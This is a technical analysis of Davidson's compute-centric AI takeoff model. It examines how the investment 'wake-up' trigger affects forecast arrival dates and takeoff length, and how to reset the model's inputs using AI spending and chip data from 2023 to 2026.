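- If spending grows quickly in one area of AI, such as software research, it usually grows quickly in the others. This correlation is strong.
- If full automation requires less effective compute, spending tends to grow faster. Davidson's reason is that investment then starts from a lower base, which makes rapid growth easier. This correlation is of medium strength.
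- If full automation requires more effective compute, the effective FLOP gap tends to be wider. This correlation is also of medium strength.

Davidson suspected that these correlations were too strong, which would make the extreme results too extreme. The fixed limits on each parameter have the opposite effect.

Epoch AI's website reports the year of wake-up alongside the other results. Its *Monte Carlo analysis* gives an 89% probability of full automation before 2100.

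| Percentile of runs | Wake-up | AI could automate 20% of research tasks | AI could automate 20% of all cognitive tasks | AI could automate all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2026.6 | 2026.8 | 2027.7 | 2029.6 |
| 20th | 2028.7 | 2028.9 | 2030.0 | 2032.7 |
| 50th | 2036.6 | 2036.7 | 2038.3 | 2043.3 |
| 80th | 2055.3 | 2055.5 | 2058.8 | 2070.3 |
| 90th | 2083.1 | 2082.2 | 2088.2 | 2100 or later |

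The median wake-up is 1.7 years before the median date for 20% of cognitive tasks. The difference between two medians can be far from the median difference. For example, the medians in the last two columns are five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years. Still, if the interval is roughly one to two years, takeoff typically starts partway through the three-year burst, so in a typical run a higher trigger makes arrival later and takeoff shorter.

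Wake-up and the automation of 20% of research tasks come at almost the same time at every percentile. Replacing the 6% trigger with 20% of research tasks should therefore change the overall distribution of dates very little, as long as research is as easy to automate as Davidson assumed. The close timing also means that a takeoff measured on research tasks, which has a median length of 4.3 years, begins at about wake-up. In the toy example, takeoff is shortest when it begins at wake-up, so moving the trigger earlier or later would lengthen it. The same change to the trigger could therefore shorten takeoff in the general economy and lengthen it in research.

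The table cannot isolate the trigger's effect. Between the 20th and 50th percentiles, wake-up moves by 7.9 years and arrival by 10.6, or about 1.3 years of arrival for each year of wake-up. In the toy example, arrival moved by a quarter of a year for each year of wake-up, and by less than half a year even with AI's help. The ratio is higher in the table because runs with an early wake-up usually also have a low training requirement, and often fast spending growth because Davidson correlated the two. Both would bring arrival forward even if the trigger stayed the same.

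The wake-up year in the best-guess run also differs from the Monte Carlo median. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts Davidson's guess at around 2034, more than two years before the median.

### Why changing one parameter at a time can mislead

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft objects that the sensitivity analysis varies one parameter while holding the others at their default values. This measures the parameter's effect only around those defaults, so the result is misleading if the effect is much larger or smaller when the others take different values.

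The table below shows how much arrival is delayed in the toy example, without AI's help, when the wake-up trigger rises from 3% to 12%.

| Growth before wake-up (OOMs a year) | Gap of 2 OOMs | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.30 | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 0.36 | 0.1 years | 0.3 years | 0.5 years |

A test at the default values would find a delay of 0.9 years. Across the nine cases, the delay ranges from 0.1 to 4.5 years and averages 1.3 years. A wider gap increases the delay because it puts 3% and 12% further apart in effective compute. Slower growth before wake-up also increases it, because AI takes longer to cover that distance and wake-up then makes a bigger difference to growth.

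Of the inputs in this table, growth before wake-up matters most and is the easiest to check. The reviewer suggested starting the FTM in 2012 and comparing its predictions with the next ten years of AI progress. Davidson fitted some parameters to that period, so a good match would be weak evidence. The comparison also couldn't test the trigger, because AI had not reached it by 2022. It could still show whether the model's early growth rates are too low.

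Combinations of changes can also have effects that no single change has. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes an experiment on the model's website, which has preset "best guess" and "conservative" scenarios. A very low value for either the allowance for parallel research or the ease of substituting AI for human researchers prevents the late explosion in AI progress. Switching to the conservative scenario also prevents it, even after the user sets those two parameters back to their normal values. The post reports a failed attempt to trace this to any of the other obvious parameters.

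The reviewer proposed three remedies:

- **Average over the other parameters.** Draw many combinations of the other parameters, measure the effect of the trigger in each and report the average. This is still an estimate of what the trigger causes.
- **Test pairs.** Measure how the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. The blog post counts sixteen main parameters in the FTM, which form 120 pairs, but a study of the trigger needs only the pairs that include it.
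- **Report correlations.** Across all the Monte Carlo runs, calculate how strongly each parameter, and each product of two parameters, is correlated with the arrival date and with takeoff length. The reviewer notes that these figures do not measure cause and effect, because the parameters vary together.

For the trigger, averaging is the most useful of the three. A correlation instead measures how much someone should change their forecast after learning the trigger's true value. For example, if Davidson had correlated the trigger with the training requirement, a low trigger would go with early arrival even if the trigger did not itself affect the arrival date.

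The reviewer also suggested measuring takeoff from wake-up instead of from the 20% point, so that readers would have one less concept to track. That would make the model easier to explain but would distort a test of how the trigger affects takeoff length. In the toy example, the time from wake-up to arrival falls from 11.0 years with a 6% trigger to 7.8 years with a 20% trigger, mostly because the measurement starts later.

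### A procedure for testing a trigger

The steps below use Epoch AI's code and its input spreadsheet. Someone who only wants a rough answer can do the first three on the model's website.

1. **Set up a baseline.** Enter current growth rates and personal best guesses for the training requirement and the gap. The 2025 update to the model, which uses newer inputs than Davidson's, moves arrival to around 2030. Record the year of wake-up, the 20% date, the arrival date and takeoff length.

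2. **Choose at least five triggers.** Include some on both sides of the 20% point, such as 3%, 6%, 12%, 20% and 30%. The code has a command that compares three values of a single named parameter, but three values can miss the point where takeoff is shortest. Convert each percentage into effective compute, and drop any trigger that AI has already passed.

3. **Run the model once for each trigger.** Leave everything else at the baseline and record the same four results. If the arrival date barely moves, compare growth just before and just after wake-up. The switch may be having little effect at any trigger, for example because developers had already raised the training share to its ceiling.

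4. **Repeat with other settings.** Start with growth before wake-up, the gap and the room left in the training share, since these determine how much a change in the trigger matters. Try a low, middle and high value of each, and include combinations such as slow early growth with a wide gap.

5. **Run a paired Monte Carlo analysis.** Draw a set of values for all the parameters except the trigger, then run the model with each trigger on that same set. Repeat this for several thousand sets and average the differences. This requires a short script that reuses the same draws. The spreadsheet has a tab for changing the correlations between groups of parameters, so the user can also repeat the analysis with weaker ones.

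6. **Report the date and the length separately.** For each trigger, give the average change in both, the range that covers most runs and the share of runs in which takeoff got shorter while arrival got later.

Pairing the runs is necessary because the effect is small compared with random variation. The standard error of a median is approximately 1/(2d√n), where n is the number of runs and d is the share of runs per year near the median. In the published results, 60% of runs have arrival dates between 2032.7 and 2070.3, so d is about 0.016. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.3 years for one analysis and about 0.4 years for the difference between two separate analyses. Halving the trigger from 6% to 3% moved arrival by 0.3 to 0.5 years in the toy examples, so comparing two separate analyses could easily miss the effect or give it the wrong sign.

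The published takeoff lengths leave out runs that don't reach full automation by 2100. A higher trigger pushes some slow runs past 2100, and these tend to have long takeoffs, so the median takeoff of the remaining runs falls even if no individual takeoff gets shorter. The user can avoid this by comparing takeoff lengths only in runs that finish by 2100 under every trigger, and by reporting separately how many runs each trigger pushes past that date.

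## Resetting the model to the spending seen since 2023

A 2025 update to the FTM estimated that effective compute in the largest training runs was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original settings. Entering the current rate into the FTM causes a problem, because 12-fold growth is about 1.1 OOMs a year and the model's rate just after wake-up is only about 0.7.

AI developers were therefore already increasing their spending faster than the model allows after wake-up. If a user enters the new growth rates for the years before wake-up and leaves the later rates alone, progress in the model slows down when investors and governments recognise what AI is worth.

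### How the switch came to work in reverse

The table compares the FTM's instantaneous rates just after wake-up with those of recent trends. The trends in spending and in computation per dollar come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026. The software trend, threefold growth a year, comes from the update.

| Growth rate | FTM just after wake-up | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 97% | 125% |
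| Computation per dollar | 26% | 40% |
| Software efficiency | 31% | 110% |
| Effective compute | 154% (0.7 OOMs) | 275% (1.2 OOMs) |

The recent total is slightly above the update's 1.1 OOMs because the 12-fold figure implies fourfold growth in training computation, and Epoch AI now estimates fivefold. Software accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the columns, so a user who updates only the spending rates will leave most of that difference uncorrected.

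A reversed switch also spoils any test of the trigger. In the toy example used earlier to test triggers, each year of delay in wake-up delayed arrival by three months. Now suppose that recent trends apply before wake-up and the old rates after it. Leaving out the training share, effective compute grows by about 0.75 OOMs a year before the trigger (0.48 from software, 0.17 from computation per dollar and 0.10 from chip spending) and by 0.4 OOMs after the burst. The formula gives:

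1 − 0.75/0.4 ≈ −0.9

With these settings, each year later that investors wake up makes the forecast arrival date more than ten months earlier.

### What the 2025 update changed

The update raised three growth rates and set each to the same value before and after wake-up.

| Input | Original, before wake-up | Original, after wake-up | Update, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training share | 55% | 110% | 150% |
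| People and capital in hardware research, as a share of world output | 1% | 14% | 14% |
| People and computing capacity in software research | 18% | about 25% | 140% |
| Spending on computation, as a share of world output | 19% | 19% | 19% |

The training share rose because the update estimated that training budgets were growing 2.5-fold a year. For hardware research, the update applied the old post-wake-up rate from the start, to reflect yearly improvements of 35% to 60% in computation per dollar. It inferred the software figure from growth in efficiency rather than from a count of researchers. Keeping Davidson's return of 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, it found that research inputs would have to grow 2.4-fold a year to explain threefold growth in efficiency, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

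These inputs also resolve an inconsistency between Davidson's documents. In the model itself, the training share grows at 110% after wake-up, so effective compute grows by about 0.8 OOMs a year during the burst, which is still below the recent trend.

The update did not change its assumptions about chip spending because the AI boom had not yet meaningfully expanded semiconductor production. AI developers were buying a larger part of the existing output, which the FTM represents as a rise in the training share. The choice matters little for takeoff, since raising the post-wake-up growth of chip spending from 19% to 40% shortens takeoff by only about four months in the update's central scenario. By a rough calculation, an extra 21 percentage points of growth for three years adds 0.27 OOMs, which is about four months of growth in effective compute at 0.8 OOMs a year.

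After these changes, the wake-up trigger has almost no effect. Every rate in the table is the same before and after wake-up. The main remaining effect is on the computing capacity that runs AIs for hardware research, which still grows much faster after wake-up.

Anyone who repeats the update should correct its units. It uses yearly increases, such as 1.5 for a quantity that grows to 2.5 times its size each year, but the FTM compounds growth continuously. An entry of 1.5 therefore multiplies the training share by 4.5 each year, and an entry of 1.4 multiplies software research inputs by 4.1. The entries that match the data are 0.92 and 0.88. The training share had about 3 OOMs of room to grow in 2022, so it reaches its ceiling in late 2026 with an entry of 1.5, but in about 2029 with 0.92. The update's arrival dates are therefore probably too early for the intended trends.

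### Lowering the requirement for full automation

The update also reduced the effective compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². It reached this figure from the abilities of existing systems:

1. It estimated the effective compute of the leading systems of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ FLOP, relative to 2022 algorithms. For Meta's Llama 3.1, published figures for model size and training data gave the physical computation. For OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the update inferred model size from the prices that customers paid.
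2. It assumed that these systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, within a range of 1% to 10%. The evidence was indirect. In one set of research engineering tests, the best models scored about as well as human experts did in four hours.
3. It kept Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes 6 OOMs. Starting from 2.5%, about 5.3 OOMs remained, which gave 2 × 10³² FLOP.

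The second step is the weakest because it depends on a percentage that nobody has measured. It also uses a share of AI research tasks to set the requirement for the whole economy. The FTM assumes that research is easier to automate than other work, so systems that can do 2.5% of research should be able to do less than 2.5% of all tasks, and correcting for this would raise the requirement.

| Changes to the model | Arrival date |
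|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The baseline of 2040 is four years earlier than the best-guess date in Davidson's summary, so the table is a better guide to the effect of each change than to the dates. The two changes together save about two years less than the sum of their separate effects, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed.

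The update then built three scenarios in spreadsheets outside the FTM, which avoided the problem with units but left out most of AI's help with research.

| Scenario | AI research tasks automatable in 2024 | OOMs from 1% to 100% | Growth in inputs | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | no slowdown | end of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | modest slowdown | 2027–28 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | severe slowdown | about 2035 |

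Their mean arrival date is 2030. With 2026 almost over, a user can drop the aggressive settings.

Lowering the requirement also lowers the compute at which wake-up is triggered. With a gap of 4 OOMs, the earlier interpolation formula puts the 6% point at about 10²⁷ FLOP, which matches the update's estimate for the systems of late 2024. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Software progress of threefold a year for three years since 2022 would make that about 1.4 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP, which corresponds to between 10% and 20% of tasks on the new curve. On the original curve, the same run falls far short of 1%. Whether the model places wake-up in the past or the future therefore depends mostly on the training requirement, so it makes sense to settle that first.

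### The update's 2026 and the recorded one

The update tied wake-up to AI that can automate 20% of AI research, which it equated with 6% of all cognitive tasks. It forecast that AI would reach that level between 2025 and 2028, and by the end of 2026 in the central scenario. It described 2026 as the year most of society wakes up, with a surge of investment in semiconductors, energy and AI companies, more public concern and more regulation. It also predicted large layoffs in some industries.

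The investment figures fit that description. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made more than $210 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year. According to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), they spent $359 billion in 2025 and, as recently as February, had planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026.

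Training costs have also grown faster than the FTM projected. Davidson's projection implied that the largest run would cost about $200 million by 2026. From the same starting point in 2022, the cost would reach $1.5 billion by 2026 at Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.5-fold a year.

Company filings show the same surge in spending among buyers of computing. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's computing bill has grown fourfold a year since 2023, while OpenAI's has grown threefold.

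The update understood Davidson's "wake-up" to mean trillions of dollars of investment at every level of the supply chain, so the spending seen since 2023 may be only part of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that world capital expenditure on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output.

There is no comparable figure for the trigger itself. Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month, but heavy use of AI doesn't measure what share of research tasks it could take over.

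### Separating chip volumes from prices

The FTM needs the growth in the quantity of hardware, but most published figures for AI spending combine this with better chips, higher prices or other costs.

Epoch AI's data make the separation simple. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate of 92%. Computation per dollar, in constant 2025 dollars, has grown at 40%. The difference is growth in real spending on AI chips:

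92% − 40% = 52%

A user who entered 92% for chip spending and then added 40% for computation per dollar would count the better chips twice. Figures for a single product can lead to the same mistake. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled because they were also more powerful.

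Two independent measures of spending growth are close to 52%. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports that capital expenditure by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has risen 70% a year since GPT-4 was released in 2023, which is an instantaneous rate of 53%. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that, in the official US national accounts, purchases of computers and related equipment grew at annualised rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025, which average 52% as an instantaneous rate.

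The agreement is partly luck. Capital expenditure includes buildings and power equipment, and about 35% of Google's technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went to data centres rather than servers and networking. The national accounts include computers that have nothing to do with AI. Some American firms also bought early in 2025 to avoid tariffs, as Panday and Gruenwald of the ratings company S&P Global point out.

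Panday and Gruenwald also report that output from US high-tech industries rose only about 14% in the year to July 2025. Much of the hardware comes from abroad, so that figure is a poor measure of world chip production, but it illustrates that purchases and production can grow at very different rates.

Higher prices have also raised AI companies' computing bills. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026. If a company tripled its computing bill while paying 30% more per hour, it got only 2.3 times as many chip-hours. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory rose from 52% of chip component costs in early 2024 to 63%. Growth in a laboratory's computing bill is therefore a poor value to use for any FTM input, especially since the bill also covers serving customers.

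Computing power sold grew about sixfold in 2023, so an average growth rate that includes that year will be too high for a forecast that starts in 2027. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

A user who has found a rate for AI chips still has to decide what "world spending on computation" covers. Both rows below give the same growth in spending on the largest training run.

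| What counts as computation | World spending | Training share | Largest run, until the share reaches its ceiling | Largest run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computation, as in the FTM | 22% | 103% | 125% | 22% |
| AI chips only | 52% | 73% | 125% | 52% |

The rows differ once the training share reaches its ceiling. Growth in spending on the largest run then falls by more than four-fifths under the FTM's definition, but by less than three-fifths if only AI chips are counted. The narrower definition is more realistic until AI chips fill most of the advanced production lines. After that, spending growth should fall towards that of the whole industry.

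### How little of a laboratory's computing goes into one run

The FTM treats the largest training run as the best measure of how much computing goes into making AI more capable. That was reasonable when a laboratory spent most of its budget on one model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) shows that laboratories no longer do this.

| Company | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
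|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The percentages cover spending on all the final runs in the period, so the largest single run took a smaller share. Because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs accounted for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

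OpenAI also spent about $1.8 billion in 2024 running models for customers, according to Epoch AI. Final training runs therefore made up about 7% of its total computing budget. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity. If the 2024 split still applied, its final runs used about 0.7% to 1% of that capacity. That is at most a tenth of the FTM's ceiling for a single run.

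Training runs can also stop growing while laboratories keep adding chips. OpenAI had increased training computation about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 broke that pattern. Epoch AI notes that training runs have grown more slowly while companies have continued to build data centres. In the FTM, the training share would fall in such a period, and only a large gain in software efficiency could account for a better system. A user who fits the software rate to those years would mistake computing used for experiments for better returns to research.

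The simpler of two reasonable repairs keeps the variable and starts it from its present level, at 1% of AI computing capacity or less. That leaves at least 1 OOM below the ceiling, and a laboratory could use much of it quickly. If OpenAI had put its entire 2024 research computing budget into one run, it could have paid for about ten times as much training. The multiple is 8 for Z.ai and 4 for MiniMax. Such a jump could happen within a year of wake-up, instead of over the three years that the FTM usually takes. But it would stop the experiments that produce software progress, so software growth should fall during the jump.

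The other repair replaces the largest run with all the computing that a laboratory uses for research and development. This fits current practice better, but the user also has to raise the training requirement by the same factor. If research computing is ten times the computing in final runs, leaving the requirement unchanged would make existing systems appear an order of magnitude closer to full automation just because the definition changed. The user would also need to reduce the separate input for computing used in software research, since the same experiments would otherwise be counted twice.

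### Three ways to reset the switch

A modeller who accepts the recent trends can **treat wake-up as past**. The "before" and "after" rates are then equal, as in the 2025 update, and the ceilings determine when growth slows. Setting the trigger below the present level of automation also starts the rapid growth in computing capacity for AIs that do research. That seems right, given how much OpenAI's researchers already spend on coding agents. This choice suits anyone who uses the lower training requirement, since the model's curve has already passed 6% in that case. The percentage at which wake-up happened no longer affects the forecast.

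Someone who expects governments and other investors to react much more strongly in future can **raise both rates**, using the recent trends as the "before" rates and setting the "after" rates higher still. Davidson's ceiling on AI investment, 10% of world output, limits how long such growth can last. If AI investment is already about 1% of world output, its share can grow only tenfold. That takes about 4.7 years if real spending grows at 52% and world output at 3%, or three years if wake-up raises spending growth to 80%. The ceiling excludes buildings and power equipment, so there is somewhat more room than this. A second wake-up also needs a trigger above the present level of automation, such as 20% of all tasks, and a reason for the higher rate. Past surges suggest that growth above 50% rarely lasts long.

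The remaining choice is to **add a slowdown at financial limits**. The update's central scenario included one because, on its forecast, the leading companies would each need close to $1 trillion by about 2030 to keep up the trend. The scenario reduced growth in training computation from fourfold a year to 3.25-fold for the 2025 generation of systems, threefold in 2027 and 2.5-fold in 2030. It slowed software progress by half as much.

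With newer data, a user can tie each step to a particular limit. The rates below are for physical computation in the largest training run and leave out software.

| Situation | Possible date | Instantaneous rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 2026 | 161% | 5-fold |
| Training runs stop getting longer | about 2027 | 127% | 3.6-fold |
| The leading laboratories can no longer increase their share of AI chips | about 2030 | 92% | 2.5-fold |
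| Capital spending grows only as fast as cash flow | when companies stop borrowing more | 61% | 1.8-fold |

Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit between 2025 and 2029. They could compensate by using more chips at once, which would prevent the first slowdown.

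The 2030 date comes from an illustrative calculation in Epoch AI's study of AI labs' computing. Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If their computing grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their growth has to match the industry's, and continued fourfold growth would require capital expenditure to more than double every year.

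The cash-flow limit is the hardest to date. Capital expenditure by the five large data-centre companies has been growing 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%, and Epoch AI calculated that expenditure would overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Google and Meta did spend more than their operations brought in that quarter. If the five companies' investment could grow only as fast as their cash flow, its instantaneous growth rate would be 21%, close to the FTM's 22% for world spending on computation.

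But companies can borrow. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing for Anthropic's data centres, much of it arranged before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. It concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The cash-flow rate should therefore start some years after the lines cross.

Modelling a slowdown, like modelling a burst that ends, requires changing the FTM's code. The financial limit should also apply to a laboratory's whole computing budget. The update compared the cost of training in a $10 billion data centre with Google's research budget and considered it affordable. But if a final training run costs $10 billion and uses a tenth of research computing, the laboratory needs $100 billion for research computing alone. It therefore reaches the financial limit with a training run a tenth as large as it would if the limit applied only to the cost of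 the run.

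## Replacing the single switch with gradual or staggered recognition

Each kind of human investment in the FTM has its own growth rates before and after wake-up, but they all switch rates in the same time step because they share the 6% trigger. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the single wake-up time as a modelling convenience and real wake-up as a gradual process that had already begun by 2023 and would intensify.

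A single switch is convenient because a user can change one number, run the model again and know what caused the difference. It is also a fair description of actors who watch each other closely. If one cloud company orders more chips, its rivals may lose customers unless they do the same, so the first company to wake up can prompt the others to follow.

The largest chip buyers moved together in 2026. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon and Google each raised their spending forecasts for the year by $20 billion between January and July, and Meta raised its range by $10 billion to $15 billion. Microsoft's July forecast was $175 billion, compared with Fitzgerald's January estimate of at least $140 billion. The four companies may only have been responding to the same demand, but that would also support giving them one trigger.

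### Why other actors might move later

The case against a single switch is that the actors who have to spend the money learn about AI in different ways and risk different things.

| Actor | Early evidence | Loss if demand disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Unreleased systems and their own use of them | Most of the company's value |
| Cloud companies | Customers' orders | Chips that lose their value in about three years |
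| Chip makers | Orders from chip designers | Factories built to run for well over five years |
| Makers of power equipment | Orders from data centres and utilities | Factories that need 10 to 30 years of demand |
| Lenders | Signed contracts and borrowers' cash flow | The loan |
| Governments | Public products and security advice | Public money and political support |

These differences can lead the actors to spend differently even if they hold the same beliefs about AI. A laboratory's shareholders gain enormously if AI exceeds expectations, while a lender gets only the agreed interest, so the lender needs stronger evidence before committing the same sum. A turbine maker might be right not to build a factory even if it is confident that demand will last five years.

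### Three replacements for the switch

The ramp, staggered triggers and jump below are illustrations and are not in the published FTM. Let *a* be the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, g₀ the growth rate of spending before wake-up, and g₁ the growth rate after it.

**A ramp** raises the growth rate gradually:

g(a) = g₀ + (g₁ − g₀) × w(a)

The weight w is 0 up to a lower level L and 1 from an upper level H. Between them, the simplest choice is a straight line:

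w(a) = (a − L) / (H − L)

The weight is roughly the fraction of investors who have woken up. A straight line means their individual triggers are spread evenly between L and H.

**Staggered triggers** keep the switch but give each kind of spending *i* its own threshold θᵢ:

gᵢ(a) = gᵢ₀ if a < θᵢ, and gᵢ₁ if a ≥ θᵢ

**A jump** multiplies the level of spending by a factor k at the time of wake-up, t*, and then applies the faster growth rate:

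S(t) = k × S(t*) × exp[g₁ × (t − t*)]

A user can combine a jump with a ramp by multiplying spending by k^w, which spreads the jump over the same range as the change in growth.

### A switch at 6% and a ramp from 2% to 15%

Suppose AI could automate 2% of tasks at the start, and that this share grows by 50% a year. It would reach 6% after 2.7 years and 15% after about five. That is close to the FTM's best-guess curve, on which AI would take 4.8 years to go from 2% to 15% if effective compute grew by 0.3 OOMs a year.

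World spending on computation grows at 6% before wake-up and 22% after it. The table sets spending at the start to 1.

| Year | Share of tasks | Growth with the switch | Growth with the ramp | Spending with the switch | Spending with the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 6% | 6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3% | 6% | 7.2% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 6% | 9.1% | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 22% | 11.8% | 1.25 | 1.28 |
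| 4 | 10.1% | 22% | 16% | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 15.2% | 22% | 22% | 1.95 | 1.78 |

Spending is slightly higher with the ramp than with the switch for a little over three years, but after five years it is 9% lower. Spending then grows at 22% in both cases, so the gap stays at 9%, which puts the ramp about five months behind.

The reason is easier to find with a formula for total growth:

S(T) = S(0) × exp[g₀ × T + (g₁ − g₀) × W]

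W is the area under the curve of w over time, measured in years of full wake-up, so two years at a weight of 0.5 count as one. By year five, W reaches 2.3 under the switch and 1.7 under the ramp.

A switch at the right level can match the ramp exactly once AI has passed 15%. If automation grows at a constant rate, that level is:

ln(a*) = (H ln H − L ln L) / (H − L) − 1

A ramp from 2% to 15% leads to the same spending after 15% as a single switch at 7.5%, whether automation grows quickly or slowly. Someone who cares only about that later spending can therefore keep the switch and move it from 6% to 7.5%.

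The faster automation proceeds, the less the ramp differs from the original 6% switch. If the share of tasks AI performs triples every year, spending with the ramp ends up 3% lower than with the switch. If the share grows by 10% a year, it takes about 21 years to rise from 2% to 15%, and spending with the ramp ends up 32% lower.

The switch and the ramp differ most if automation stalls inside the range. If it stays at 5% for ten years, wake-up never happens with the switch and spending rises 1.8-fold, while with the ramp it rises 2.6-fold. If automation stalls at 7% instead, spending rises 9-fold with the switch and 3.4-fold with the ramp. The two-point difference in automation changes the result by a factor of five with the switch and by less than a third with the ramp. Nobody can measure automation to within two points, which is a good reason to use a ramp in any scenario where progress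 slows.

A ceiling on the training share instead brings the two versions closer together. If the share is flat before wake-up and grows at 75% after it, it rises 5.6-fold in five years with the switch and 3.7-fold with the ramp. But if the share can rise only tenfold in total, it reaches its ceiling within six and a half years in both cases, and the difference in training share disappears.

These comparisons hold the path of automation fixed. In the FTM, extra spending also speeds up automation, so the ramp's early lead would bring its later stages forward slightly.

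### Laboratories first, chip makers later

Staggered triggers can produce a burst of growth, a pause and then renewed growth, which neither a switch nor a ramp can. In this example, automation follows the same path as before, but laboratories start raising the training share at 2% automation, while world spending on computation speeds up only at 10%. The training share again grows at 75% and can rise tenfold. The table shows spending on the largest training run, which is world spending on computation multiplied by the training share.

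| Year | Single switch at 6% | Staggered triggers at 2% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| 7 | 30 | 25 |
| 10 | 59 | 48 |

With staggered triggers, laboratories reach the maximum training share in about three years. Chip makers wake up almost a year later, and until they do, spending on the largest run can grow only as fast as the chip supply, at 6%. The single switch overtakes the staggered version about halfway through the sixth year.

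Including the FTM's feedback could make the pause last longer, because slower growth in training runs slows automation and so delays the moment when AI reaches the chip makers' threshold. Staggering would bring arrival forward for a forecaster who expects AI to automate everything within five years, but would probably delay it for one who expects that to take ten.

### How much a jump adds

In the long run, a jump has the same effect on the level of spending as waking up earlier by:

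ln(k) / (g₁ − g₀) years

If spending grows 6% a year before wake-up and 22% a year after, doubling it at the trigger is equivalent to waking up 4.3 years earlier. In the worked example, this doubling raises spending after five years from 1.95 to 3.9, a far bigger change than replacing the switch with the ramp.

A jump makes sense only for inputs that are available to buy immediately. A laboratory can take over computing capacity that others were using, but a jump in orders for new chips would mostly raise prices. The *Takeoff speeds report* predicts a similar delay for AI software researchers, because the field would first have to attract and train them.

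*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI* uses a related concept, the overhang, a reserve that developers could use up quickly. In that model, more investment can greatly increase the maximum speed of takeoff if timelines are short, partly because developers can run more AI researchers when takeoff begins. A test should therefore vary the size of the jump and the amount of computing that AI could use for research together.

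### Who moved when, from 2024 to 2026

Spending by chip buyers rose much faster than investment by the companies that supply them.

| Group | Earlier investment | Later investment |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | about $250 billion in 2024 | $720 billion to $740 billion forecast for 2026 |
| TSMC | about $30 billion a year over five years to 2025 | $52 billion to $56 billion planned for 2026 |
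| Five largest makers of chip-making equipment, including research | about $8 billion a year over 25 years | – |
| Three largest makers of gas turbines | about $5 billion a year in 2025 | – |

The 2024 figure follows from Fitzgerald's calculation that the four buyers spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. Their annual spending therefore almost tripled in two years, while TSMC's plan for 2026 is less than double its earlier average.

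The supplier figures come mostly from *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, which describes a "fab capex overhang", meaning that companies were already paying far more for AI hardware than the factories cost to build. Nvidia used about a fifth of TSMC's capacity in 2025. By the post's calculation, which spreads TSMC's investment over five years, Nvidia turned about $6 billion worth of factories into $200 billion of revenue. One year of that revenue almost matched what the five equipment makers had spent on research and capital investment in 25 years.

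These figures are limited evidence of staggering. A 25-year average is a poor guide to what equipment makers spend today, and the turbine makers' $5 billion covers all their divisions. Even with good data, low investment would not prove that a supplier had failed to recognise AI's value. TSMC's fear of overbuilding, for example, is compatible with a firm belief in AI.

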